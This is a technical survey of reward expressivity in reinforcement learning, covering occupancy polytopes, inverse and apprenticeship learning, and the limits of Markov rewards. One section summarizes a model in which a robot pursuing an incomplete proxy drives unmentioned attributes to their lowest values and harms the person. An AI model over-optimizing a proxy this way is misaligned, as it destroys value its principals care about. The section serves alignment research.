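# Which behaviors a restricted class of reward functions can make optimal

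## What it means for a reward to make a behavior optimal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. The designer chooses the reward instead of programming the behavior step by step, and a successful learner ends up with whatever behavior earns the most reward.

The choice of reward is never completely free. A reward may have to be a weighted sum of a few measured quantities, or it may have to come from a neural network that reads only text. The reward class is the set of rewards from which the designer or a learning algorithm may choose. Only some behaviors earn the most under at least one reward in the class, and theorists have worked since about 2000 on telling them apart from the rest.

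*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a teacher who sets a grading policy to get students to study regularly. If the grade depends only on the final exam, a student may skip the homework and cram the night before. A grade that also counts homework and attendance gives the student a reason to work all term. Now suppose that school rules let only the exam count. The teacher can still choose among many grading scales, but each gives the same grade to a crammer and a steady worker with the same exam score. If a student would score the same either way and finds cramming less effort, none of these scales makes steady work the better choice.

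*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares reward to a language. The numbers are its syntax, preferences over behavior are its meaning, and one can ask what any such language can express.

### Environment, policy and value

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which combines an environment with a reward. The environment consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a start state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state.

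The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect from the start state, with later payments shrunk by the discount factor:

V(π) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ]

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps from now counts about 0.35 times as much as the same reward now. A policy is optimal when no other policy has a higher value. Several policies may be optimal, but at least one of them is always deterministic.

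The rewards here are Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. In a fixed environment, we can average over the next state and write any such reward as r(s,a), as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) does. A narrower class contains only rewards r(s), which depend on the state alone.

An environment with two states, A and B, is enough to show most of what follows. The agent starts in A and alternates between A and B whatever it does. In each state it can take action 1 or action 2, and the discount γ is 0.9. The agent is in A at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so the discounted number of visits to A is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/0.19, or about 5.26. For B it is 0.9/0.19, or about 4.74. The two add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. There are four deterministic policies, π₁₁, π₁₂, π₂₁ and π₂₂, where the first subscript is the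 action taken in A and the second is the action taken in B. This notation comes from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which also uses two states and two actions.

The choice of reward class already matters a great deal in this environment. Every policy visits A and B equally often, so a reward on states alone gives every policy the same value, 5.26 r(A) + 4.74 r(B). A reward under which all policies are equally good is a trivial reward. Zero everywhere is the obvious example, but trivial rewards need not look empty. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, gives the general form. Pick any number v(s) for each state and set

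r(s,a) = v(s) − γ · (expected v of the next state).

Under this reward, every action is optimal in every state, and no other kind of reward has that property. The immediate reward for an action exactly offsets the action's effect on future value. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and one action leads to a state with value 10 while another leads to a state with value 0. The second action gets 9 more immediate reward, so the two actions are equally good.

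### Four demands on a reward

A reward realizes a behavior if it makes the behavior optimal, which can mean at least four things.

- The behavior is one of the optima, possibly tied with others.
- The behavior is the only optimum.
- A whole set of policies is exactly the optimal set, so that all of its members tie for the top and every other policy is worse.
- The reward ranks all policies correctly, including the bad ones.

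Being one of the optima is a very weak requirement. The zero reward gives every policy a value of zero, so every policy is optimal under it, including the one the designer most wants to avoid. Any class that contains such a trivial reward can therefore make every policy optimal in this sense. Abel and colleagues face this problem when they compute rewards by linear programming, which maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. The zero reward satisfies every constraint of the form "this policy is worth at least as much as that one", so they exclude it by requiring a gap of some positive size ε wherever two policies should not tie.

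Ties of this kind are rare when the reward can be anything. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), every pattern of visits is optimal under a constant reward, but a reward drawn from any continuous distribution has a unique optimal pattern with probability one. A restricted class of rewards may not have this property. In the two-state environment, for example, every state reward is trivial.

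Being the only optimum is a substantive requirement, but it is easy to meet when r(s,a) can be chosen freely. For any deterministic policy whose action depends only on the current state, suppose the reward is +1 when the agent takes that policy's action and −1 otherwise. The policy then earns +1 at every step, for a value of 1/(1 − γ). Any other policy's value is lower by 2D, where D is the expected discounted number of steps on which it takes a different action. The difference is zero only if the other policy never deviates in a state it reaches.

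*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the same construction with 0 and −1. Doubling that reward and adding 1 gives the version above, and neither step changes how policies compare. Skalse and Abate conclude that if a task is just a desired deterministic policy, whether a reward can express it is a nearly trivial question. Skalse and colleagues trace the idea to Leike and colleagues (2018), who covered history-dependent policies by letting the reward depend on history too.

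The exception for states that the agent never reaches is unavoidable. Abel and colleagues give an environment in which the agent never reaches the second state. The policies π₂₁ and π₂₂ differ only in that state, so they have the same value under every reward. This is harmless for most purposes because the two policies produce the same behavior.

The table shows the construction at work in the two-state environment, with π₁₂ as the desired policy.

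| Policy | Value, zero reward | Value, +1/−1 reward for π₁₂ | Value, same reward with payments in B doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁₁ | 0 | 0.53 | −4.21 |
| π₁₂ | 0 | 10 | 14.74 |
| π₂₁ | 0 | −10 | −14.74 |
| π₂₂ | 0 | −0.53 | 4.21 |

Both of the non-zero rewards make π₁₂ the only optimum, but the second-best policy is π₁₁ under one and π₂₂ under the other. A designer can therefore use them interchangeably only if the ranking below the optimum doesn't matter. Skalse and Abate argue that it does, because training in a complex environment seldom reaches the exact optimum.

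Making a behavior the only optimum can be harder than making it one of the optima, depending on the class of rewards. If r(s,a) can be chosen freely, a small bonus for following an optimal deterministic policy makes it the only optimum. But the reward with the bonus may lie outside a restricted class. Wu and colleagues study a defender of a computer network who plants decoys to mislead an attacker. The defender can only add non-negative reward at certain states, up to a fixed budget. They show that even in quite ordinary cases, no allowed reward gives the attacker a unique best response. The defender's result then depends on how the attacker breaks ties, which is a good reason to want the intended behavior to be the only optimum.

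### Occupancy measures and their polytope

Value is a complicated function of the policy, because a change of action in one state alters how often the agent visits the others. It becomes simple after a change of variables. The occupancy measure of a policy, written m(s,a), is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The value formula adds up payments step by step. Grouping the same payments by state and action instead gives

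V(π) = Σ r(s,a) · m(s,a),

with the sum running over all pairs of state and action. This is the inner product of two lists of numbers. The reward supplies the price of each state–action pair and the occupancy measure supplies the quantity. For π₁₂ in the two-state environment the quantities are 5.26 for action 1 in A, 4.74 for action 2 in B, and zero for the other two pairs.

None of the quantities m(s,a) can be negative, and the total for each state must equal its share of the starting probability plus γ times the flow into it from all state–action pairs. In the example, the total for A is 1 + 0.9 × 4.74 = 5.26 and the total for B is 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74. Wu and colleagues note that any list of quantities that meets both conditions is the occupancy measure of some policy. Dividing m(s,a) by the total for state s recovers the policy. If that total is zero, the agent never visits s, and the policy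 there can be anything. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) uses the same correspondence for problems that end after a fixed number of steps.

Since all the conditions are linear, the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-sided figure like a polygon or polyhedron but in any number of dimensions. Its corners are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. Wu and colleagues prove this in two steps. They first show that the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy can't be the average of two others, so it must be a corner. It is zero for every action the policy never takes, and two non-negative numbers average to zero only if both are zero. The other two policies would therefore have to choose the same actions in every state the policy visits, which would give them the same occupancy measure. The second step shows that every corner comes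 from a deterministic policy. A corner is by definition the unique maximum of some linear function, which here means of some reward. Every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so that policy's occupancy measure must be the corner.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give the dimension of the polytope as the number of states times one less than the number of actions. With two states and two actions, the polytope is therefore two-dimensional, even though there are four state–action pairs. In the running example it is a rectangle, with the quantity of action 1 in A on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 5.26, and the quantity of action 1 in B on the vertical axis, from 0 to 4.74. The top right corner is π₁₁, the bottom right is π₁₂, the top left is π₂₁ and the bottom left is π₂₂. A policy that tosses a fair coin in both states is at the center.

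In this picture a reward is a direction, and the optimal policies are the points of the figure that lie farthest in that direction. These points form a face of the polytope, which for the rectangle is a corner, an edge or the whole figure. The +1/−1 reward for π₁₂ points down and to the right, so its face is a single corner. A reward of +1 only for action 1 in A points straight to the right, so its face is the whole right-hand edge, which contains π₁₁, π₁₂ and every mixture of the two. A trivial reward has no direction, and its face is the entire rectangle. In general, as *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) also shows, the optimal set consists of the optimal deterministic policies and every mixture of them. Two opposite corners do not form a face, so no reward can make exactly those two optimal among the deterministic policies.

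The same picture explains why the +1/−1 construction works only for deterministic policies. A policy that randomizes in a state it visits is not a corner, so it can never be the only optimum. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. A reward can make this policy optimal, but only by making "always rock" optimal as well.

A restricted reward class allows only some reward directions. Suppose the reward in the two-state environment can depend on the action but not on the state, with c₁ for action 1 and c₂ for action 2. Then π₁₁ has value 10c₁, π₂₂ has value 10c₂, π₁₂ has value 5.26c₁ + 4.74c₂, and π₂₁ has value 4.74c₁ + 5.26c₂. If c₁ is larger, π₁₁ is the only optimal policy, and if c₂ is larger, π₂₂ is. The other two are optimal only when c₁ = c₂, a trivial reward under which all four policies tie. This class can therefore make all four policies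 optimal if ties count, but only π₁₁ and π₂₂ if the optimum must be unique.

### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models face the same question. In much of a language model's training, the reward comes from a reward model, a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers usually fit the reward model to comparisons in which people choose the better of two responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. In the terms used above, the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and each episode lasts one step.

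When each prompt has one right answer, a score of 1 for that answer and 0 for anything else can replace the +1/−1 reward. *RM-R1* (2025), a paper on reward models that reason before they score, proves that answering correctly is then the only optimal deterministic policy, except on prompts that occur with probability zero. But this score requires a way to recognize the right answer. A reward model has to approximate the score from examples, and the functions its network can compute form a reward class. If none of those functions scores the desired response highest, collecting more comparisons will not help.

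## 2000 to 2020: rewards built from a fixed list of features

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a behavior and looks for rewards that would make it optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) had in mind teaching skills by demonstration and working out what reward a natural system maximizes. They began by characterizing all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal, including those under which other policies do equally well. For a finite environment, this gives a test of whether any candidate reward makes the policy optimal.

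### The condition for a policy to be optimal

Suppose the reward depends on the state alone, and write R for the list of rewards, one per state. A deterministic policy π is optimal in every state exactly when

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a.

P_π is a table of transition probabilities whose row for state s gives the chance of each next state when the agent takes the policy's action in s. P_a is the same table for an agent that takes action a in every state. The factor (I − γP_π)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, so its entries are the expected discounted visits to each state from each starting state. Multiplying this matrix by R gives the value of following π from each state. Each row of the condition compares the expected value of the next state after the policy's action with its expected value after a.

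*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of course slides by Oh, derives the condition from Bellman's optimality principle, which says that a policy is optimal in every state exactly when no single change of action would improve it. The immediate reward R(s) is the same whatever the agent does in s, so it cancels when actions are compared, and only the value of the next state matters.

The zero reward always satisfies the condition because it makes the left side zero. Any constant reward also satisfies it, because each row of P_π and P_a sums to 1, so the left side is again zero.

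A two-state environment illustrates what the test rules out. From either state, A or B, the agent can go to A or to B. For the policy "always go to B", both rows of the condition reduce to R(B) ≥ R(A). For the policy that alternates between the states, the row for A requires the value of B to be at least that of A, and the row for B requires the reverse. The two values must therefore be equal, which happens only if R(A) = R(B). Alternation is thus optimal only under constant state rewards, which are trivial.

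*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) describes this geometrically. Each row of the matrix product is an arrow with one coordinate per state, and a reward makes the policy optimal if its angle with every arrow is at most 90 degrees. If the arrows surround the origin, as the two opposite arrows for alternation do, then according to the paper no non-zero reward works. This has to mean no non-constant reward, since constant rewards make every policy optimal. If all the arrows lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin, a reward can make the policy strictly better than every alternative. In the borderline case, a non-constant reward can make the policy optimal but never strictly so. A tiny error in the estimated transition probabilities can move a borderline problem into either of the other two categories.

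Many rewards usually pass the test, an ambiguity that later work on identifiability examined in detail. Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among them, preferring the reward that most clearly separates the policy from its alternatives. For each state, they measured the gap in expected value between the policy's action and the next best action, then added up the gaps. They subtracted λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values, a penalty that favors simple rewards with many zeros. Maximizing the result is a linear program, subject to the optimality condition and a cap of R_max on each reward's absolute value.

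For "always go to B" the program maximizes

2(R(B) − R(A)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|).

If λ is below 2, the answer is R_max in B and −R_max in A. If λ is above 2, the penalty outweighs the gap and the answer is zero again. For alternation, the answer is zero at any positive λ, because only constant rewards are allowed and they produce no gap. Komanduru and Honorio make such failures easier to notice by requiring every gap to be at least 1 and then minimizing the total size of the rewards. Under that requirement, the problem has no solution for the alternating policy.

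### Apprenticeship learning

A separate reward for every state is impractical when there are millions of states, so Ng and Russell also considered rewards built from features. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) used such rewards in a method for learning from an expert. Its main example was highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, distance to other cars, choice of lane and much else. Abbeel and Ng admitted that, although they could drive competently, they could not write down the right weights for these features.

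They assume that someone can at least list what matters. Each state s has a list of k features φ(s), with values between 0 and 1, and the reward is the weighted sum R(s) = w·φ(s). The value of a policy is then

V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π).

The list μ(π) contains the policy's feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature. The policy's value under any reward in this class depends only on these k numbers, however complicated the policy is.

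The algorithm looks for a policy whose feature expectations are close to the expert's:

1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations μ_E by averaging over the demonstrations.
2. Pick any starting policy and compute its feature expectations.
3. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
4. If t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
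5. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the optimal policy for the reward w·φ, add it to the list, and return to step 3.

At the end, some mixture of the policies on the list has feature expectations within ε of μ_E. The apprentice draws one policy from the mixture at the start of each run and follows it throughout.

The apprentice can perform nearly as well as the expert without knowing the expert's true weights w*. The difference between their values is w*·(μ(π) − μ_E), which is at most the length of w* times the distance between μ(π) and μ_E. Abbeel and Ng assume that the length of w* is at most 1, so once that distance is at most ε, the difference in value is also at most ε, whatever w* is. They prove that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features, and that 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability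 1 − δ. With 15 features, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 1 on a scale where values reach 10, and δ = 0.05, that is about 19,000 demonstrations.

In practice, far fewer were enough. In a driving simulator with 15 features, one author demonstrated each of five styles for two minutes, and the algorithm produced driving that looked like each of them. It gave collisions a weight of −0.08 for the style that avoided them and +0.23 for the style that hit as many cars as possible.

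The guarantee depends on the true reward being linear in the features. Suppose it is w*·φ(s) plus a remainder e(s) that the features don't capture. The remainder can change the value of each policy by up to max|e|/(1 − γ), so two policies with matching features can differ in value by up to twice that amount. With γ = 0.9, a remainder of at most 0.05 per step allows a difference of 1 in value. Abbeel and Ng call this a graceful degradation, which is accurate when the remainder is small, but the remainder is large if the features leave out something important. The simulator's features recorded the car's lane and its distance to the nearest car in that lane. A driver who weaves constantly can spend the same share of time in each lane and keep the same distances as one who rarely changes lanes, so the apprentice could match the smooth driver's features while weaving.

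The weights need not be the expert's either. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares them to a classifier that tells the expert apart from the apprentice's attempts so far. The comparison fits step 3 well, because the weights change each round to pick out whatever the apprentice still gets wrong. The algorithm can therefore succeed even when no single set of weights makes the expert's behavior optimal.

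*Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (Ambainis and Lim, 2025) still uses the linear assumption. Its version for quantum computers makes each round quadratically faster in the number of features but slower as the tolerance shrinks.

### Known signs and noisy experts

An apprentice that matches the expert also matches the expert's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) avoided this by shrinking the reward class. It assumes the designer knows the sign of each feature's weight and can therefore define the features so that more of each is always better, other things being equal. The weights are then non-negative and sum to 1. Learning becomes a zero-sum game in which the apprentice picks a mixture of policies and an opponent picks the weights that make the apprentice do worst relative to the expert.

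The apprentice can always do at least as well as the expert. For any weights the opponent chooses, some policy is optimal and so does no worse than the expert, and by von Neumann's minimax theorem the order of play doesn't change the result. If the apprentice can beat the expert on every feature, it does strictly better than the expert whatever the weights. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, and the method works even without an expert.

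Syed and Schapire tested their method in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove slowly, tried to hit other cars and left the road, with 2.23 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's method copied this driving faithfully, while Syed and Schapire's drove at medium speed, had no collisions and stayed on the road. Their method could not learn bad driving as a goal, because no reward in its class gives credit for a collision. A designer who is unsure of a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative, but doing so for every feature removes the method's advantage, and the learner goes back to imitating the expert.

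*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) deals with noisy experts. Many different mixtures of behavior can match the expert's feature expectations, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy, which adds the fewest assumptions beyond the match. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the probability of a path is then proportional to exp(w·f), where w is the reward weights and f is the path's total for each feature. Paths with higher reward are more likely, but every path has some chance. Zero weights no longer fit all behavior, because they predict that all paths are equally likely. The method has the same performance guarantee as before and still relies on features.

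### Which behaviors a linear reward can make optimal

Abbeel and Ng point out that the set of feature expectations attainable by policies and their mixtures in an environment is convex. It contains the segment between any two of its points, because mixing two policies gives a point on the segment between their feature expectations. Each feature expectation is a weighted sum of the quantities m(s,a), so a linear map takes the occupancy polytope to this set. The set is therefore also a polytope, usually with fewer dimensions, and corners of the occupancy polytope can end up inside it.

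Suppose that a policy's feature expectations μ* lie in the interior of the set of achievable feature expectations. For any non-zero weights w, the set also contains μ* + δw for some small positive δ. The value of that point is higher by δ times the squared length of w, so μ* is optimal only when w = 0. If μ* lies on the boundary, some plane touches the set there without cutting into it, and weights perpendicular to that plane and pointing away from the set make μ* optimal.

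A policy is optimal under some nontrivial linear reward exactly when its feature expectations lie on the boundary of the attainable set. For it to be the only optimal policy, its feature expectations must lie at an exposed corner, a point that is strictly best for some choice of weights, and no other policy can share them. In a finite environment, every corner is exposed.

Redundant features add a complication. A car is always in exactly one lane, so its lane features sum to 1, and equal weights on all of them give a constant reward. The attainable set then has no thickness in at least one direction, like a sheet of paper in a room. Whether a point is in the interior or on the boundary depends on its position within the sheet, and any weights perpendicular to the sheet give a trivial reward.

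The earlier class of rewards that depend on the action but not the state is an example. Its two features count uses of each action, so they map the rectangle of occupancy measures onto the segment from (10, 0) to (0, 10). The policy π₁₂ is a corner of the rectangle but is mapped to the interior of the segment, which is why no reward in that class makes it the only optimal policy.

### A balanced option that no weights can favor

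A person has one day to spend on two projects, and the features are the progress on each. Working on only one project gives (1, 0) or (0, 1), and doing nothing gives (0, 0). Splitting the day gives (0.45, 0.45) because switching wastes a tenth of the time. The person wants both projects to move forward and always splits the day.

With weights w₁ and w₂, the split day is worth 0.45(w₁ + w₂), and it is optimal only when both weights are zero. To be optimal, it must be worth at least 0, w₁ and w₂, so the sum of the weights can't be negative. If the sum is positive, the larger weight is at least half of it, so one of the single projects is worth more than the split day. If the sum is zero, the split day is worth zero, so neither weight can be positive and both must be zero. Geometrically, the other three options form a triangle, and the split day lies inside it, near the long edge. Without the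 loss from switching, it would be on that edge at (0.5, 0.5) and could tie for best with nonzero weights. If splitting the day gave more than 0.5 on each project, it would be a corner and could be the only optimum.

The table shows how often each method above would choose each option after learning from a person who always splits the day. These frequencies can be worked out by hand. Here, Abbeel and Ng's method starts from the policy of doing nothing.

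| Option | Person | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| First project only | 0% | 45% | 50% | 32% |
| Second project only | 0% | 45% | 50% | 32% |
| Split the day | 100% | 0% | 0% | 28% |

Abbeel and Ng's apprentice matches the person's feature expectations exactly and never splits the day. Syed and Schapire's apprentice picks one of the two projects at random with equal probability, which gives it an expected value of 0.5 on each feature and a higher expected reward than the person under every reward in the class. The maximum entropy fit gives both features a weight of about 1.5. It predicts a split day 28% of the time, but an agent that maximized the fitted reward would always pick a single project. More demonstrations would not change these results, because the calculation already assumes perfect knowledge of what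 the person does.

Adding a feature for balance, such as the smaller of the two progress figures, solves this. The feature is 0.45 for the split day and 0 for everything else. With a weight of 1 on all three features, the split day has a reward of 1.35 and each single project has a reward of 1. If the other two weights stay at 1, any balance weight above about 0.22 makes the split day the best option. In three dimensions all four options are corners, and all three methods recover the split day. The same limit applies to a language model's reward model if its score is a weighted sum of fixed features.

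Abbeel and Ng noted that a separate feature for every state–action pair would allow any reward, and they left open the problem of constructing features automatically.

### When the reward leaves something out

The balance feature was a new combination of two existing measurements. Sometimes, however, the reward has no access to something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how much harm this can do.

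In their model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so not all attributes can be high at once. The person gives a robot a proxy, a substitute objective that depends on only J < L of the attributes. The proxy can be any continuous function that increases in each attribute it includes, so it need not be linear. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy reaches its maximum.

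If this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy. One of the paper's examples is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best outcome is 5 for each, a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement and no attribute can fall below zero, those two rise to 7.07 each, the others drop to zero, and the total is 14.1.

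That loss is limited because the attributes can't fall below zero. By the main theorem, the loss can be arbitrarily large when, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact, which here means bounded. Moving far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than u. This condition holds if and only if, for every level u, every incomplete proxy and every unmentioned attribute, optimizing the proxy drives utility down to u or lower, provided that the attribute can fall far enough.

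One direction has a short proof. Compactness guarantees that one of the feasible states worth at least u has the highest proxy score among them. From that state, the robot can give up some of the attribute the proxy omits and use the resources to raise the proxy further. To approach the proxy's maximum, it must therefore enter states worth less than u.

Diminishing returns are the typical cause. Take two attributes with x + y ≤ 0 and utility 2 − e^(−x) − e^(−y). The maximum utility is 0, at x = y = 0. A robot that maximizes only x will raise it at the expense of y. With y = −x, utility is −1.1 at x = 1, −18 at x = 3 and −146 at x = 5. If utility were simply x + y, the condition would fail, and the robot could trade y for x forever without losing utility.

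The theorem applies to a robot that pursues a fixed proxy to the limit. In the recommender example, utility rises before it falls, so an incomplete reward can be useful if someone stops the optimization in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze two ways to do better, assuming smooth functions and returns that don't increase.

One remedy is to keep the robot from changing any attribute that the proxy leaves out. The proxy can then be the person's own utility with those attributes fixed at their current values, so any increase in the proxy also increases the person's utility. This is difficult because the robot has to leave many attributes unchanged that nobody has listed.

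The other remedy is to let the person revise the proxy at regular intervals. This gives no guarantee if the robot is wasteful, because it might wreck an unmentioned attribute for a negligible gain, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If the robot wastes nothing, the person can build the proxy from the J attributes where a unit of resources adds the most utility. Small steps then increase the person's utility until the J + 1 most valuable attributes have equal marginal value. Combining the two remedies works best. If the proxy at each interval covers only the attributes with the highest and lowest marginal value, and the robot holds the rest fixed, the world converges to the person's optimum. A series of incomplete rewards can therefore reach an outcome that no fixed reward in the class would.

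### Noticing that no reward in the class fits

Revising the reward helps only if someone notices that a feature is missing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a way for a robot to detect this from human input. In one scenario, a person pushes a robot arm down so that it carries cups closer to the table, but the robot's features don't include distance to the table. A standard learner would still pick whichever available reward best explained the push, however poorly, and might change its behavior in some irrelevant way.

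Bobu and colleagues' robot estimates a parameter, β, alongside the weights. It assumes that the probability of a human action is proportional to exp(β × reward), so a β of zero describes a person who acts at random, and a very large β describes one who acts almost perfectly. Earlier methods usually fixed β in advance, but this robot updates a joint belief about β and the weights after each input. If the class contains a reward close to the person's own, a high β fits well. If the person looks almost random under every reward in the class, β stays low for all of them, and the robot can conclude that the class is missing something.

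The person who splits the day between two projects would set off this alarm. The maximum entropy fit is also the best fit of this kind, so no choice of weights and β gives the split day a probability above 28%, compared with 25% for choosing at random. With the balance feature added, the probability can get arbitrarily close to 100%.

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with seven joints, using demonstrations and physical corrections, but only for motion planning with a few features. They expect it to have more trouble with richer classes of rewards. A flexible class can often fit a single correction fairly well by accident, so the robot attributes the remaining mismatch to a small human error instead of a missing feature. It then needs many varied corrections to detect that no single reward in the class fits them all, because each correction may fit some reward on its own.

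## 2004 to 2021: which behaviors a Markov reward can single out

A designer who isn't limited to a fixed list of features can assign any number to each state-action pair. The reward class then contains every Markov reward, so no behavior is ruled out because a feature is missing. Reinforcement learning researchers had mostly assumed that such a reward could express any goal. But in 2021 Abel and colleagues found tasks that no Markov reward can express, even in an environment with two states.

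### Two claims about what reward can do

The best-known statement of the assumption is the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. The wording is loose enough that it isn't obvious what would count as a counterexample. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues later worked out which preferences the hypothesis requires. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, who had all worked on the 2021 study, describe the hypothesis in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) as a way to organize thinking about goals, much like the expected utility hypothesis before it. They recommend staying open to other ways of describing an agent's goals.

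In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) instead hypothesized that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward by an agent acting in its environment. A squirrel that acts to minimize hunger has to recognize good nuts, plan where to hide them and remember where they are. Even a reward of +1 for each round pebble might lead an agent to learn about tides, use vehicles or set up a company that collects pebbles. Nobody in these examples picks the reward to produce a particular ability. Many different rewards would lead to similar abilities, because those abilities help with almost any goal in a rich environment.

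Silver and colleagues warn against confusing their hypothesis with Sutton's, which is about whether some reward fits a given goal. They also remark in passing that a suitably chosen reward can in principle encode any behavior. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a behavior and what the reward may depend on. In their setting, agents and environments can respond to the whole history of an interaction. Abel and colleagues considered only Markov rewards, partly because these are standard in the field and partly because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

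### The designer's task and the learner's reward

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, and a learner, Bob. Alice has a task in mind and knows the environment. She chooses a reward, and Bob learns to maximize it. This setup separates what Alice wants from the signal she uses to convey it, so she can describe the task without mentioning reward, and one can then ask whether any reward conveys it.

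Her description can take one of three forms:

- A set of acceptable policies. Alice lists the deterministic policies that she would be happy with, and all others are unacceptable.
- A policy ordering. Alice says which deterministic policies are better than, worse than or exactly as good as which others. She can leave some pairs unranked.
- A trajectory ordering. Alice ranks sequences of N states and actions, and the reward must rank their discounted totals in the same way. She might, for example, accept either reaching the goal safely within 30 steps or reaching a halfway point within 20.

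Orderings let Alice rank different failures. In a grid with a goal square and a fire, an agent that walks into the fire and an agent that never leaves the start both fail to reach the goal, but Alice may strongly prefer one to the other.

A reward can fit a set of acceptable policies in two ways. In the equal version, the acceptable policies are exactly the optimal deterministic policies. In the range version, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one.

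The environment in which the agent alternates between A and B shows the difference. With γ = 0.9, the value of each policy is

V(πᵢⱼ) = 5.26 r(A,i) + 4.74 r(B,j).

Suppose that every policy except π₂₂ is acceptable. A reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 gives π₁₁ a value of 10, π₁₂ a value of 5.26, π₂₁ a value of 4.74 and π₂₂ a value of 0. This reward satisfies the range version, but no reward satisfies the equal version, as the next calculation shows. Bob also learns less from a reward that satisfies only the range version. If he maximizes this one, he will settle on π₁₁ without learning that Alice would be just as happy with π₁₂ or π₂₁. Abel and colleagues treat the equal version as the standard one.

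They also assume that the environment is finite, the discount factor is fixed, and only the value from the start state matters. Their theory does not address how easily Bob can learn from a given reward.

### Each action in exactly one state

Suppose Alice wants Bob to use each action in exactly one state, so that π₁₂ and π₂₁ are the acceptable policies. The task resembles the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. These two policies are opposite corners of the rectangle of occupancy measures, and opposite corners do not form a face. The algebra is just as short. Under any reward,

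V(π₁₂) + V(π₂₁) = V(π₁₁) + V(π₂₂),

because each side is 5.26 times the sum of the two rewards in A plus 4.74 times the sum of the two rewards in B. If π₁₂ and π₂₁ are both optimal with value V*, the left side is 2V*. Neither π₁₁ nor π₂₂ can be worth more than V*, so each must be worth exactly V*. All four policies are then optimal and the reward is trivial.

The range version also fails, because if π₁₂ and π₂₁ were each better than both of the others, the left side of the equation would be larger than the right. The same equation rules out the equal version when every policy except π₂₂ is acceptable, because if the other three all have value V*, then π₂₂ does too. For trajectories, too, a two-step total is r(A,i) + 0.9 r(B,j), so no reward can rank both trajectories that switch actions above both that repeat one.

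Abel and colleagues' main theorem is that, for each of the three forms of task, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward can realize in it. Abel and Ho later described the part about acceptable policies as holding in any finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with only one state, a policy is just a choice of action, so a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the rest expresses any set of acceptable policies.

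Alice still cannot express the exclusive-or task with a reward function if she can also choose the transition probabilities or the discount factor. Suppose π₁₂ and π₂₁ are both optimal in some other environment with the same states and actions. If both reach B, then both actions are optimal in each state, so all four policies are optimal. If one of them never reaches B, changing its action at B does not change its value, so the resulting policy, which is either π₁₁ or π₂₂, is also optimal. In both cases an unacceptable policy is optimal.

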